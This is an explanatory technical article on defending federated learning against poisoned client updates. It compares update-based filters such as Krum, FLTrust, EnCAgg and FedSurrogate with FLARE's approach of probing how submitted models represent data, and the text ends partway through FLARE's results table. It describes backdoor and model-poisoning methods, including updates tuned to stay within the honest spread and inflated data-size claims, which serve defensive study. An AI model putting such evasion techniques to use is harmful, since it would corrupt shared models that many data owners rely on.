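# Filtering poisoned client updates in federated learning by detecting anomalies in embedding space

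## Federated learning, poisoning, and what the server can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. These owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters, called an update. The server merges the updates into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with typed messages and personal photographs in mind. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank among the method's uses.

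The server cannot check the clients' data because the data never leave the clients. A client can train on corrupted examples or make up its update, and either way the server receives only a list of numbers. Researchers call both attacks poisoning. Defences differ mainly in what the server examines. In one family of defences, the server examines embeddings, the vectors that a neural network computes from its inputs, and leaves out the clients whose embeddings look abnormal.

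### One round, and one bad update

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ then runs stochastic gradient descent (many small corrections, each of which lowers the model's error on a batch of examples) on its own $n_k$ examples, often for several passes, and ends with parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. It returns these, or the difference $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, which amounts to the same thing because the server knows the starting point. The server then takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

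$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients chosen for the round. McMahan and colleagues named this rule Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. In their test on handwritten digits, averaging the parameters of two neural networks failed to give a working network when the two had started from different random parameters. When both started from the same parameters and trained on different examples, the averaged network did better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg matches the second case because every client in a round starts from $w_t$.

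A one-parameter example shows how a single client can corrupt the average. Suppose the parameter is 1.00 and five clients take part, each with 100 examples. Four honest clients return 1.08, 1.10, 1.10 and 1.12, which average 1.10. The fifth returns 0.10, which lowers the average to 4.50 / 5 = 0.90, so the parameter falls instead of rising. If the fifth client can guess that the honest values sum to about 4.40, it can move the average to any value it chooses. For example, it can send −4.40 to bring the average to zero. It can also lie about how much data it holds, because the server weights each client's value by the number of examples it reports. If it claims 400 examples, its weight rises from one fifth to one half, and returning 0.10 lowers the average to 0.60.

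A value like −4.40 is easy to spot beside four values near 1.10. A value of 1.06 is harder to spot but still pulls the average down to 1.092, and the client can repeat this small error every round. Much of the contest between attackers and defenders is over this tradeoff between how far an update moves the average and how easy it is to detect.

### What the attacker tampers with

In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels but not the inputs. For example, a client with images of handwritten digits might label its 1s as 7s and then train as instructed, so its update is computed correctly from mislabeled data. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites work on this attack in which the attacker controlled 10 to 40% of the clients.

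In a triggered backdoor attack, the attacker usually adds a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint pattern of noise, to some training images and relabels them as a chosen class. The model learns to associate the trigger with that class but still classifies other images normally. The surveys differ on whether relabelling is part of the attack. Liang and colleagues hold that a backdoor attack leaves labels unchanged, whereas NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats that as a special variant, the clean-label backdoor, which typically needs more poisoned samples to work. NIST's usage fits the attacks better, because BadNets, the best-known early backdoor, relabelled its images, as does the attack on federated learning in *SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025).

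In untargeted data poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model perform worse overall rather than on particular inputs. The attacker may change labels at random, add noise to the inputs that disrupts training even though every label is correct, or do both. These attacks tend to need a lot of poisoned data. NIST points out that they are also detectable, because a large drop in accuracy shows up in routine monitoring. However, the server cannot tell from the drop which client caused it.

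Model poisoning alters only the update and leaves the inputs and labels unchanged. The crudest version reverses the sign of an honest update. Li and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which the attacker takes the mean and standard deviation of the updates from the clients it controls, then shifts the mean by some multiple of that deviation so that the result stays within the normal spread. Liang and colleagues report that recent work rates model poisoning a greater threat than data poisoning. This is to be expected, because a model poisoner can directly send any update that a poisoned dataset would have produced, along with many that no dataset would produce. Attackers also combine the two methods by training on triggered images and then enlarging the update so that it survives the averaging. However, NIST notes that most backdoors introduced through updates fade once the compromised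 clients stop taking part regularly.

### Embeddings, CLIP and prompt learning

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a vector, called the picture's embedding or representation. The widely used ViT-B/16 encoder takes in about 150,000 pixel values and, in the version Khan and colleagues use, outputs 512 numbers. Training gives pictures with similar content nearby embeddings, even when their pixels have little in common.

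A frozen encoder's parameters stay fixed after its original training, so it maps the same picture to the same vector on every client and in every round. This matters for detection because it makes embeddings from different clients directly comparable, which they would not be if each client had trained its own encoder.

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors in one shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pictures with their captions. They formed all $N \times N$ combinations of picture and caption from each batch of $N$ pairs, and adjusted the encoders to raise the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the $N$ true pairs and lower it for the rest.

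To classify a picture, CLIP needs no further training. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and the text encoder turns the sentences into vectors. With $f(x)$ for the image embedding and $g(s_i)$ for the embedding of the sentence for class $i$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p(y=i \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x), g(s_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(f(x), g(s_j))/\tau\big)}$$

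The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the model separates close scores. Radford and colleagues learned it during training but capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. At that cap, if a picture has similarity 0.30 to "dog" and 0.25 to "cat", the model assigns "dog" a probability of 99.3%. An attacker who can move the image embedding slightly towards another class's text embedding can therefore change the predicted class. *Rethinking Expert Training for Model Merging with Prompt Learning* (2026) uses the same decision rule, predicting the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding.

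The wording of the sentence affects accuracy, and prompt learning trains the prompt instead of searching for good wording. *An Empirical Study of Federated Prompt Learning for Vision Language Model* (2025) writes the text encoder's input as $[v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_L, \text{CLASS}]$, where CLASS is the class name and the $v$'s are vectors that replace "A photo of a" and need not correspond to real words. Gradient descent adjusts only these vectors, leaving both encoders frozen.

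*PromptFL* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2022) applies prompt learning to federated learning. Each client downloads CLIP once, trains prompt vectors on its own labelled pictures and uploads only those vectors. The server averages them and sends the average back. With ViT encoders, the prompts make up about 0.01% of the parameters. Guo and colleagues estimate that a phone would download 600 MB in total, whereas ordinary federated training of a 100-million-parameter model over 100 rounds would move 40 GB in each direction. A prompt of four 512-number vectors, the length Khan and colleagues use, contains 2,048 numbers.

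Such a small update gives an attacker less to manipulate. The attacker cannot change the image encoder, so a backdoor has to act through the text side, using prompts that the server averages with those from other clients.

### Three places to look

The most direct evidence of data poisoning is in the raw inputs and their labels. NIST describes many methods that clean a training set by finding and removing unusual samples, but these methods require access to the training set, which the server in federated learning never receives.

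The server does receive the updates, and it can inspect them without any extra work from the clients. Krum and the other robust aggregation rules operate on these updates. But an update combines the effects of every example a client used, so a few poisoned images may change it only slightly.

The remaining place to look for anomalies is in embeddings, where two different procedures often share one name. In the first, the server runs every submitted model on the same set of images, which it holds itself, so any difference between the resulting embeddings comes from the models. Clients send only their updates and do not choose the images. However, a backdoored model may look normal on images that lack the trigger.

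In the second procedure, each client runs the same fixed encoder on its own training images and sends the embeddings to the server alongside its update, so differences between clients' embeddings reflect their data. Khan and colleagues' defence, SABRE-FL, works this way. It brings the server much closer to the source of data poisoning, but requires clients to send information that ordinary federated learning does not ask for. The embeddings also give the server no direct information about the update, so a client could submit embeddings of clean images with a prompt that it trained on poisoned ones. If the server receives only image embeddings, it also cannot detect flipped labels, because an image encoder does not use the label.

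The difference between the procedures is clearest in federated prompt learning, where clients don't alter the image encoder. The second procedure still works on image embeddings, but the first can't use them to distinguish clients because all the vectors will match. For the first procedure, the server would have to compare the text embeddings that the submitted prompts produce.

### How to score a detector

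Anomaly detection flags items that differ from what is normal. With embeddings, the simplest version computes the mean $\mu$ of vectors from data that the server trusts, then scores a new vector $z$ by its distance from that mean, $d(z) = \lVert z - \mu \rVert$. Refinements such as the Mahalanobis distance account for the spread of the trusted data, so that a deviation counts for more in a direction where normal vectors hardly vary. The detector flags $z$ when $d(z)$ exceeds a threshold. To judge a client, it can average the scores of that client's vectors or count how many of them it flags. The term is sometimes used more loosely. For example, the "anomaly detector" in SABRE-FL is a classifier trained on both clean and poisoned embeddings.

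Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and a detector flags 12, of whom 9 are malicious and 3 honest. Precision, the share of flagged clients that are malicious, is 9/12, or 75%. Recall, the share of malicious clients that the detector catches, is 9/10, or 90%. The false positive rate, the share of honest clients that it flags, is 3/90, or 3.3%. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Precision also depends on how common attackers are. With one malicious client in 100 and the same recall and false positive rate, precision drops to about 21%, so roughly four of every five excluded clients are honest. Experiments in which a quarter of the clients attack will therefore overstate the precision of a detector meant for a setting where attackers are rare.

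Two further measures apply to the final model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that it classifies correctly. Attack success rate, which Khan and colleagues call backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the attacker's label. An attack can succeed without lowering clean accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, with a quarter of the clients malicious and no defence, the attack reached a success rate of 93.9% on photographs of aircraft, while clean accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 32.3% without an attack. The same attack reached only 16.3% on photographs of pets. A low success rate does not necessarily indicate a backdoor, because a model without one also misclassifies some inputs as the attacker's class.

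### Honest clients who look strange

All of these methods compare a client with some standard of normality, but honest clients in federated learning differ a great deal. McMahan and colleagues call data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) when one client's examples may be an arbitrarily bad guide to the data as a whole. They regard this as a defining feature of federated learning because the data on a phone reflects one person's habits.

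Uneven data alone can disrupt training. In an extreme non-IID test by Guo and colleagues on images of everyday objects, the accuracy of a full ViT model under federated fine-tuning fell from 93.1% to 29.9%. Prompt learning stayed at 94.1% on the same test, but its accuracy on flower species dropped from 90.5% to 74.8%. *Federated Adaptive Prompt Tuning for Multi-Domain Collaborative Learning* (2022) makes the more general point that a single shared prompt struggles to serve clients from diverse domains.

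Anomaly detection can also mistake honest clients with unusual data for attackers. A phone whose owner types in Catalan sends an update unlike those from neighbouring phones. A hospital that treats mostly children may submit a model that represents the server's scans of adults in an unusual way. If the server's reference embeddings come from household objects, the embeddings from a client with satellite images will be far from them whether or not its images contain a trigger. A strict threshold excludes such clients, so the shared model never learns from the people whose data it most lacked, while a looser threshold makes it easier for attackers to avoid detection. NIST cites a result showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

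Khan and colleagues split each dataset among clients in increasingly uneven ways. On the aircraft photographs, with their filter on, the attack success rate was 0.1% under the least uneven split and 89.6% under the most uneven.

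## The case for inspecting the updates themselves

However a malicious client alters its data, it can harm the shared model only through the update that the server averages in, so the most direct defence is to check that update. Because the server already has the update, clients need no extra encoder and disclose nothing more.

Checking updates also covers attacks that a check on data would miss. If a client trains honestly and then reverses the sign of its update, its images are normal, so a filter based only on images or their embeddings would accept the update. The client also cannot substitute false evidence, as it could under SABRE-FL, because the server averages the same update that it checks. The approach can also be applied to models for text, heart traces and news recommendations, because they all have parameters. One obstacle is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that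 reveals only the sum of the updates to the server.

There is also a theoretical argument that an attacker can't do much damage with a normal-looking update. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, considered a linear regression in which malicious clients add noise $\psi$ to their updates. They give the resulting shift in the expected parameters, without printing the proof, as

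$$f_a\Big(\mathbb{E}[\psi] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\eta \sum_{i} \langle \psi, x_i\rangle\, x_i\Big]\Big)$$

Here $f_a$ is the malicious clients' share of the total weight in the average, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the $x_i$ are training examples. Both terms in the bracket scale with $\psi$, so halving the noise halves the damage. An attacker with little weight therefore has little effect unless it sends an update far from the normal ones. Much of the dispute over update-based defences is about whether this holds for neural networks.

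### Rules that rely on an honest majority

Krum, which dates from 2017, replaces the average with a single client's update. Suppose the server receives $n$ updates and assumes that at most $f$ are malicious. It scores each update $u_i$ by adding up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, a set written $N(i)$, and adopts the update with the lowest score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

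In a small example, five clients, A to E, each send an update with two parameters. The server assumes one attacker, so each score uses 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 neighbours. Client E is malicious, and client D is honest but has unusual data.

| Client | Update | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 2 (to B), 5 (to C) | 7 |
| B | (2, 3) | 1 (to C), 2 (to A) | 3 |
| C | (3, 3) | 1 (to B), 5 (to A or D) | 6 |
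| D | (5, 2) | 5 (to C), 10 (to B) | 15 |
| E | (−4, −3) | 50 (to A), 72 (to B) | 122 |

The server adopts B's update, (2, 3). The plain average of all five would have been (1.4, 1.4), while the four honest clients average (2.75, 2.5). Krum removes the attacker's influence but also discards the updates of three honest clients. Its guarantee requires $n > 2f + 2$, so attackers must make up less than half of the clients. It tolerates one attacker among five clients and 48 among 100.

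To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the values that the clients sent for each parameter and takes the middle one. In the example this gives (2, 2), an update that no client sent. The trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. With one value cut from each end, the result is (2, 2.33). Both rules require fewer than half of the clients to be attackers, the trimmed mean because the server must cut at least as many values from each end as there are attackers. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, put the limit for the trimmed mean at $m/2 - 1$ attackers among $m$ clients. All three rules give a first parameter of 2, below the honest average of 2.75, because they discount client D.

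### Replacing the majority with a reference

FLTrust, from 2020, avoids the majority assumption by giving the server a small clean dataset. In each round the server trains the current model on this dataset, as a client would, to get its own update $u_0$. It gives client $i$ a trust score of $\max(0, \cos(u_i, u_0))$, rescales the client's update to the length of $u_0$, and averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score. An update more than 90 degrees from $u_0$ gets no weight, and the rescaling stops a client from gaining influence by sending a very large update.

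If the server's own update in the example is (2, 2), client E has a cosine of −0.99 with it and is excluded. Client D, the outlier by Krum's measure, stays in with a score of 0.92, and the other three clients score between 0.95 and 1.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, tested these rules on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Under one attack in which up to 60% of clients sent poisoned updates, the model trained with FLTrust reached 79.4% accuracy. Models trained with Krum, the median or the trimmed mean reached 9.8% to 11.2%, about the same as guessing. FLTrust's drawback is that someone has to collect the dataset it relies on. Gabrielli and colleagues object that FLTrust makes the server act as a client and so changes the federated learning protocol.

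FLDetector, from 2022, compares each client with its own past. An honest client trains on the same data each time, so its updates should change smoothly as the shared model moves. The server predicts the client's next update as

$$\hat{u}_i^{\,t} = u_i^{\,t-1} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

where $H_t$ estimates the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes when the parameters change. The server measures the distance between predicted and actual updates, averages it over several rounds and removes clients whose average stays high. Gabrielli and colleagues report that FLDetector struggles when there are many attackers and fails when clients' data differ greatly.

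Their own filter, FLANDERS, forecasts the whole matrix of client models from earlier rounds and drops the clients furthest from the forecast. They designed it for federations where attackers outnumber honest clients. To check that honest clients are more predictable, they followed one honest and one malicious client through 50 rounds on handwritten digits. The honest client's models were more predictable under each of four attacks, but the test covered only one pair of clients on an easy dataset. The forecast also uses only the previous round, which is a problem when clients take part irregularly. If a client missed that round, the server instead uses the distance between the client's model and the current shared one. If the server samples 1% of a large population of phones each round, it will have to do this for about 99% of the clients it picks.

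### Learning what a normal update looks like

Li and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder to recognise normal updates. This neural network compresses each update into a short code and then reconstructs the update from that code. An autoencoder trained only on normal examples reconstructs abnormal ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an update is abnormal. The paper describes its method as detection in "low-dimensional embeddings". These are embeddings of updates, because the autoencoder takes in model parameters rather than clients' images or sentences.

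To build the detector, the server first trains the task model centrally on its own data and saves the weights after every step. It takes a random sample of the entries in each set of weights and trains the autoencoder, which has a code of 100 numbers, on these shorter vectors. During federated training, it passes every client's update through the autoencoder and excludes the clients whose reconstruction error is above that round's mean. Since the threshold depends on all the updates in the round, an attacker can't know it beforehand.

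The experiments used 100 clients per round, 20 to 50 of them malicious, on three tasks. For handwritten digits (MNIST), most clients had examples of only two digits. For handwritten characters (FEMNIST), each client was one writer, and for the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140), each client was one user. Li and colleagues report F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. The detector scored 1.00 on all three tasks when attackers added random noise, and between 0.97 and 1.00 when they reversed the signs of their updates. Its scores against backdoors were 1.00 on digits, 0.93 on tweets and 0.87 on characters.

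These scores are good, but the test conditions favoured the detector. The server's data were the test portions of the same three datasets, so they matched the clients' data in task and style and covered all their classes. The experiments do not show how the detector would perform with reference data from elsewhere. The threshold is also crude. Some client is always above the mean unless all the errors are equal, so the server excludes at least one client in practically every round, even without an attack. In a run with only honest clients, Li and colleagues found a negligible loss of accuracy, which suggests that these exclusions did little harm when there were 100 clients. They might do more harm in a federation of ten hospitals.

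Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, object that an autoencoder of this kind needs many honest updates to train on, which are hard to get. Their alternative needs only a public dataset covering every class in the task. The server trains a reference model on part of this dataset and records the activations (the layer's outputs) of the last convolutional layer for each example. It joins these activations to the example itself and the model's confidence score, then fits a one-class support vector machine to the combined data. This type of model learns a boundary around a single class of data and flags whatever falls outside.

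When a client submits parameters, the server loads them into the reference architecture, runs the held-back public examples and counts the percentage that the support vector machine flags. It rejects the client if the percentage exceeds

$$P = h_{\text{test}} + \alpha\,\lvert h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{train}}\rvert$$

where $h_{\text{train}}$ and $h_{\text{test}}$ are the percentages flagged for the reference model on the two parts of the public data, and Raza and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. Although the client sends only an update, the server judges how the resulting model responds to inputs. This puts the design close to FLARE, a defence that compares the internal representations of submitted models.

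Raza and colleagues tried eight attacks on two tasks, sorting heartbeats from electrocardiograms (ECG) into five classes and recognising 14 activities, such as climbing stairs, from motion sensors. On the ECG task, the threshold for excluding a client was 25% of its examples flagged. Honest clients had 9.7–22.1% flagged and malicious ones 47.7–100%. On activity recognition, the threshold was 30%, with honest clients at 10.0–23.5% and malicious ones at 81.2–100%. The detector classified every client correctly, but there were only three clients, one of them malicious, and the two honest ones each had 40–50% less data for a single class. Even that mild imbalance brought one honest client within three percentage points of exclusion on the ECG task. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that the method will miss small amounts of poison, that they tested no attack designed to evade it, and that it suits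 only tasks whose classes stay stable.

### What distance between parameters misses

A network's behaviour depends on which parameters change and in what combination, but the distance between two updates reduces all their differences to a single number. Suppose a model has a million parameters and each honest client's value for each parameter varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.001. Two honest updates will then typically be $\sqrt{2 \times 10^6 \times 10^{-6}} \approx 1.414$ apart. If an attacker adds a change of length 0.2 to an otherwise honest update, its distance from an honest one typically rises to $\sqrt{2 + 0.04} \approx 1.428$, an increase of 1%. If the added change falls on a few parameters that matter for a backdoor, it may still make the model behave quite differently on triggered inputs.

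This objection is much weaker in federated prompt learning, where a client may send only 2,048 numbers. With the same spread per parameter, honest updates would be about 0.064 apart, and adding a change of length 0.2 to one of them would raise its distance from the others to 0.21, more than three times as far as usual. A prompt attack might need a much smaller change, so the comparison shows only that honest variation hides a change of a given size less well.

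Real clients also do not vary independently around a common centre. In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) measured how often existing defences exclude honest clients when data are split unevenly. They used several image datasets and 20 clients, four of them malicious. FLAME, a 2022 defence that clusters updates, then clips them and adds noise, excluded nearly every attacker but also about 32% of honest clients, or roughly five of the 16. Snowball, which also clusters updates, excluded about 88% of honest clients. These exclusions reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, the model reached 56.8% accuracy on clean images with FLAME, compared with 69.8% for plain averaging under the same attacks.

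The most damaging evidence comes from attacks tuned to resemble honest updates. Zhang and colleagues ran two of them on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. The table gives the final model's accuracy under the two attacks, separated by a slash.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Up to 10% malicious | Up to 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.0% | 37.1% / 43.3% | 16.8% / 15.6% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% / 71.4% | 17.2% / 17.1% |
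| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% / 32.6% | 16.5% / 17.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2% | 36.2% / 38.2% | 16.7% / 17.1% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% / 53.4% | 20.2% / 19.0% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% / 80.6% | 80.7% / 80.4% |

Two malicious clients in 20 were enough to halve the accuracy of a model protected by the median or the trimmed mean, and neither rule did better than plain averaging under these attacks. Updates that looked nearly normal did severe damage even at low weight, contrary to the hope raised by the linear-regression argument. Even FLTrust, which has clean reference data, lost about 25 points. Krum withstood the attacks when 10% of clients were malicious, but it lowers accuracy by more than eight points when there is no attack. The loss was larger on a news-recommendation task, where Krum scored 52.9 without an attack and plain averaging scored 65.2, on a ranking measure for which guessing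 gives 50.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

EnCAgg, the defence in the table's last row, assumes that the server knows some clients are honest, at least two and at most half of all the honest ones. In each round, the server projects the updates onto the two directions in which they differ most and groups those that lie close together. It sets the grouping radius from the distances between the known honest clients' updates, and treats the group that contains these updates, or lies nearest to them, as honest. A small neural network then generates artificial points around the edge of that group. These points can link the group to honest updates slightly outside it, so that a second round of grouping can add those updates. The server averages the real updates in the final group and discards the artificial points.

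A projection onto two directions can miss an update that looks normal in those two but differs elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested EnCAgg against an attacker who knew the defence and could see the honest updates. With up to 60% of clients malicious, EnCAgg reached 94.7% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for FLTrust, the next best. This is better evidence than most papers on update filters offer, but it comes from a single adaptive attack, which the defence's designers devised themselves.

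The known honest clients probably account for most of the benefit. When Zhang and colleagues removed both the projection and the artificial points in a news-recommendation test with 10% malicious clients, performance fell by only about 1.3 points. An operator that has vetted several hospitals could supply known honest clients, but this would be much harder for one whose clients are anonymous phones.

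FedSurrogate addresses the spread among honest clients. It assumes that backdoors change a few layers of a network much more than the rest, which makes them harder to detect with a distance over all the parameters. In each round, the server finds the five layers where the clients' updates disagree most in direction and groups the clients using only those layers. It then checks the result against a score accumulated over many rounds, so one odd update does not necessarily lead it to classify an honest client as malicious. If it still judges a client malicious, it replaces only the suspect layers with those of the most similar trusted client and gives the repaired update a weight of 0.3.

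Abacha and colleagues report an attack success rate of at most 2.1% for three kinds of backdoor on four image datasets. The filter caught at least 98.8% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 9.1% of honest ones. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 averaged 66.7%, ten points above FLAME and three below plain averaging. These results largely answer the complaint that update filters must sacrifice honest clients, at least for the one degree of unevenness tested. The method still requires an honest majority. The paper also describes the review step inconsistently. It presents high scores as a sign of honest clients, but its rule readmits suspects with low scores, so anyone rebuilding the filter would need to check the published code.

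*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, December 2025) learns the normal spread from the federation itself. For the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds, the server assumes that no client is attacking. It takes the gradient of each client's last layer, computes the cosine similarity between these gradients, splits the clients into two clusters and treats the larger, denser one as honest. From that cluster it records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarity scores. In later rounds it accepts a client only if its score lies within a set number of standard deviations of $\mu$. The method needs no outside data, but clean opening rounds are also a form of trusted data, because an attacker present from the start would help define what counts as normal.

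Sameera and colleagues tested GShield against label flipping with unevenly split data and 50 clients, half of which took part in each round. They measured how often the final model still recognised the class whose labels the attackers had changed. With five clean rounds and a quarter of the clients malicious, this rate was 76.8% for GShield on one network-intrusion dataset and below 1% for Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME. On a second intrusion dataset, it was 83.7% for GShield and 53–60% for the others. The gap was smaller on pictures of clothing, where GShield reached 92.3% and the others 80.5–88.8%.

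The headline claim of a 43 to 65 point improvement comes from a single setting, in which 5% of the clients were malicious. The best of the four competing methods scored 36.2% in that setting, but all four scored between 60.2% and 79.9% with twice as many attackers. More attackers should make the task harder, so the results probably depend a good deal on which clients happen to be malicious or on chance differences between runs.

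GShield is clearly faster than the alternatives, taking 0.36 seconds on the clothing pictures, compared with 0.71 for Krum and 1.86 for FLAME. It saves part of that time by examining only the last layer, which may also be a weakness. Abacha and colleagues tested FedGrad, an older defence that also compares last-layer gradients, against a backdoor designed to be stealthy. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, FedGrad caught 1% of the malicious clients and wrongly flagged at least 98% of the honest ones. Sameera and colleagues leave backdoors and adaptive attackers to future work.

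## The case for probing how a submitted model represents data

Two models can have nearly the same parameters and behave very differently, so an update that lies close to the others may still come from an attacker. In *FLARE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 attack whose malicious model can be as close to the honest models as they are to one another, yet assigns the attacker's label to chosen inputs. They propose that the server run each submitted model on a few inputs of its own and compare the vectors the models compute internally.

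This check uses only the updates that clients already send, so a client cannot pass it by submitting embeddings of clean data. The server needs a few clean inputs and must see each update separately, which secure aggregation prevents. Raza and colleagues' defence also runs submitted models on the server's data, but it compares them with a reference model that the server has trained. In FLARE, the server compares the clients' models with one another, and about ten images are enough.

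### How FLARE sets each client's weight

FLARE, first published in 2022, uses the network's penultimate layer, just before the layer that outputs class probabilities. In the networks that Wang and colleagues trained on small images, this layer has 128 neurons, so each image yields a vector of 128 numbers.

Before the first round, the server trains the starting model on its auxiliary images instead of choosing random parameters. Honest clients' models are then more likely to classify those images correctly and represent them similarly. In each round, the server adds client $i$'s update to the current model and runs the resulting model on its $m$ auxiliary images to get a set of $m$ vectors, $R_i$.

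The server then compares every pair of clients using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(R_i,R_j)=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\Big[\sum_{a\neq b\in R_i}k(a,b)+\sum_{a\neq b\in R_j}k(a,b)\Big]-\frac{2}{m^2}\sum_{a\in R_i}\sum_{b\in R_j}k(a,b)$$

The Gaussian kernel $k(a,b)$ is close to 1 for nearby vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If all three averages are 0.8, the MMD is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.6 = 0. If the average between the sets drops to 0.1 and the other two stay the same, the MMD is 1.4. Wang and colleagues also print $m(m-1)$ as the denominator of the last sum, which gives that term about 11% more weight when $m$ is 10.

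For each client, the server lists the half of the federation with the lowest MMD to it. A client's count $c_i$ is the number of other clients' lists on which it appears. The server converts the counts into weights with a softmax and uses them to average the updates $u_i$:

$$S_i = \frac{\exp(c_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j/\tau)}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_i S_i\,u_i$$

Wang and colleagues set the temperature $\tau$ to 1. These weights replace FedAvg's data-size weights, so a client gains nothing by overstating how many examples it holds.

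With ten clients, each list has five names and the counts add up to 50. Suppose one client is malicious and appears on no list.

| Clients | Count | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Five honest clients | 6 | 0.154 |
| Four honest clients | 5 | 0.057 |
| One malicious client | 0 | 0.0004 |

The attacker's weight falls from 10% under an equal average to 0.04%. However, an honest client with a count of 6 also gets 2.7 times the weight of one with a count of 5. Larger federations magnify this effect because counts can differ by more. With 80 clients and the same temperature, each list has 40 names, and a client on ten more lists than another would get about 22,000 times its weight. The server could then rely on a handful of clients and discard most of the honest updates, much as Krum does.

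Wang and colleagues chose counts over average MMD to resist collusion. Attackers who submit nearly identical models have a very low MMD to one another, which could bring their average below that of an honest client. If three of ten clients collude, each appears only on the other two colluders' lists, for a count of 2, and together they get about 0.5% of the weight. If five collude, the two groups can have identical patterns of counts, so the server cannot tell which is honest.

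### What FLARE's two propositions prove

Wang and colleagues support the choice of layer with two mathematical results. Let $r$ be an image's penultimate vector and $\omega_k$ the weights that connect this layer to the output for class $k$. According to the first proposition, the network prefers class $k$ to class $l$ when

$$\lVert r-\omega_l\rVert^2-\lVert r-\omega_k\rVert^2 \ge \lVert\omega_l\rVert^2-\lVert\omega_k\rVert^2$$

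Expanding the squares reduces this to $r\cdot\omega_k \ge r\cdot\omega_l$, the ordinary softmax rule. The squared form is useful for picturing how the network compares an image's vector with a template for each class. It applies equally to honest and malicious models, so it does not distinguish them.

The second proposition concerns the probability vectors $q_1$ and $q_2$ that result from two penultimate vectors:

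$$\lVert q_1-q_2\rVert \le \lVert\Omega\rVert\,\lVert r_1-r_2\rVert$$

Here $\Omega$ contains the templates for all classes. If two models share $\Omega$ and give very different outputs for an image, their penultimate vectors for that image must differ too. But two honest models can have distant vectors and still give the same output.

An attacker can also get around the inequality in two ways. It can change $\Omega$ and leave the penultimate vectors unchanged, since it can send any parameters, although Wang and colleagues argue that all clients will have similar templates because they start from the same model and train briefly. It can also build a backdoor that leaves outputs on clean images unchanged, in which case the inequality does not require the vectors to differ. The claim that poisoned models represent clean images differently therefore depends on experiments.

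### FLARE's results

The main experiments used ten clients and three image datasets: Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and Kather (colorectal cancer tissue). Each client had an equal share of the data and took part in all 20 rounds. The server held ten clean images from a single class. In the backdoor tests, one client was malicious and kept its update close to the average honest update. The table covers semantic backdoors, in which the trigger is a natural feature of the image, such as stripes on clothing. Each cell gives two success rates, the first for an attack designed to defeat Krum and the second for an attack designed to defeat the median.

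| Aggregation rule | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Kather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 8.3% / 58.3% | 26.7% / 56.7% | 41.6% / 91.7% |
| Krum | 98.3% / 98.3% | 100% / 96.7% | 86.7% / 51.6% |
| Median | 45.0% / 78.3% | 53.3% / 85.0% | 33.3% / 78.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 43.3% / 68.3% | 33.3% / 53.3% | 41.7% / 75.0% |
| FLTrust | 40.0% / 0% | 0% / 20.3% | 19.4% / 7.2% |
| FLARE | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

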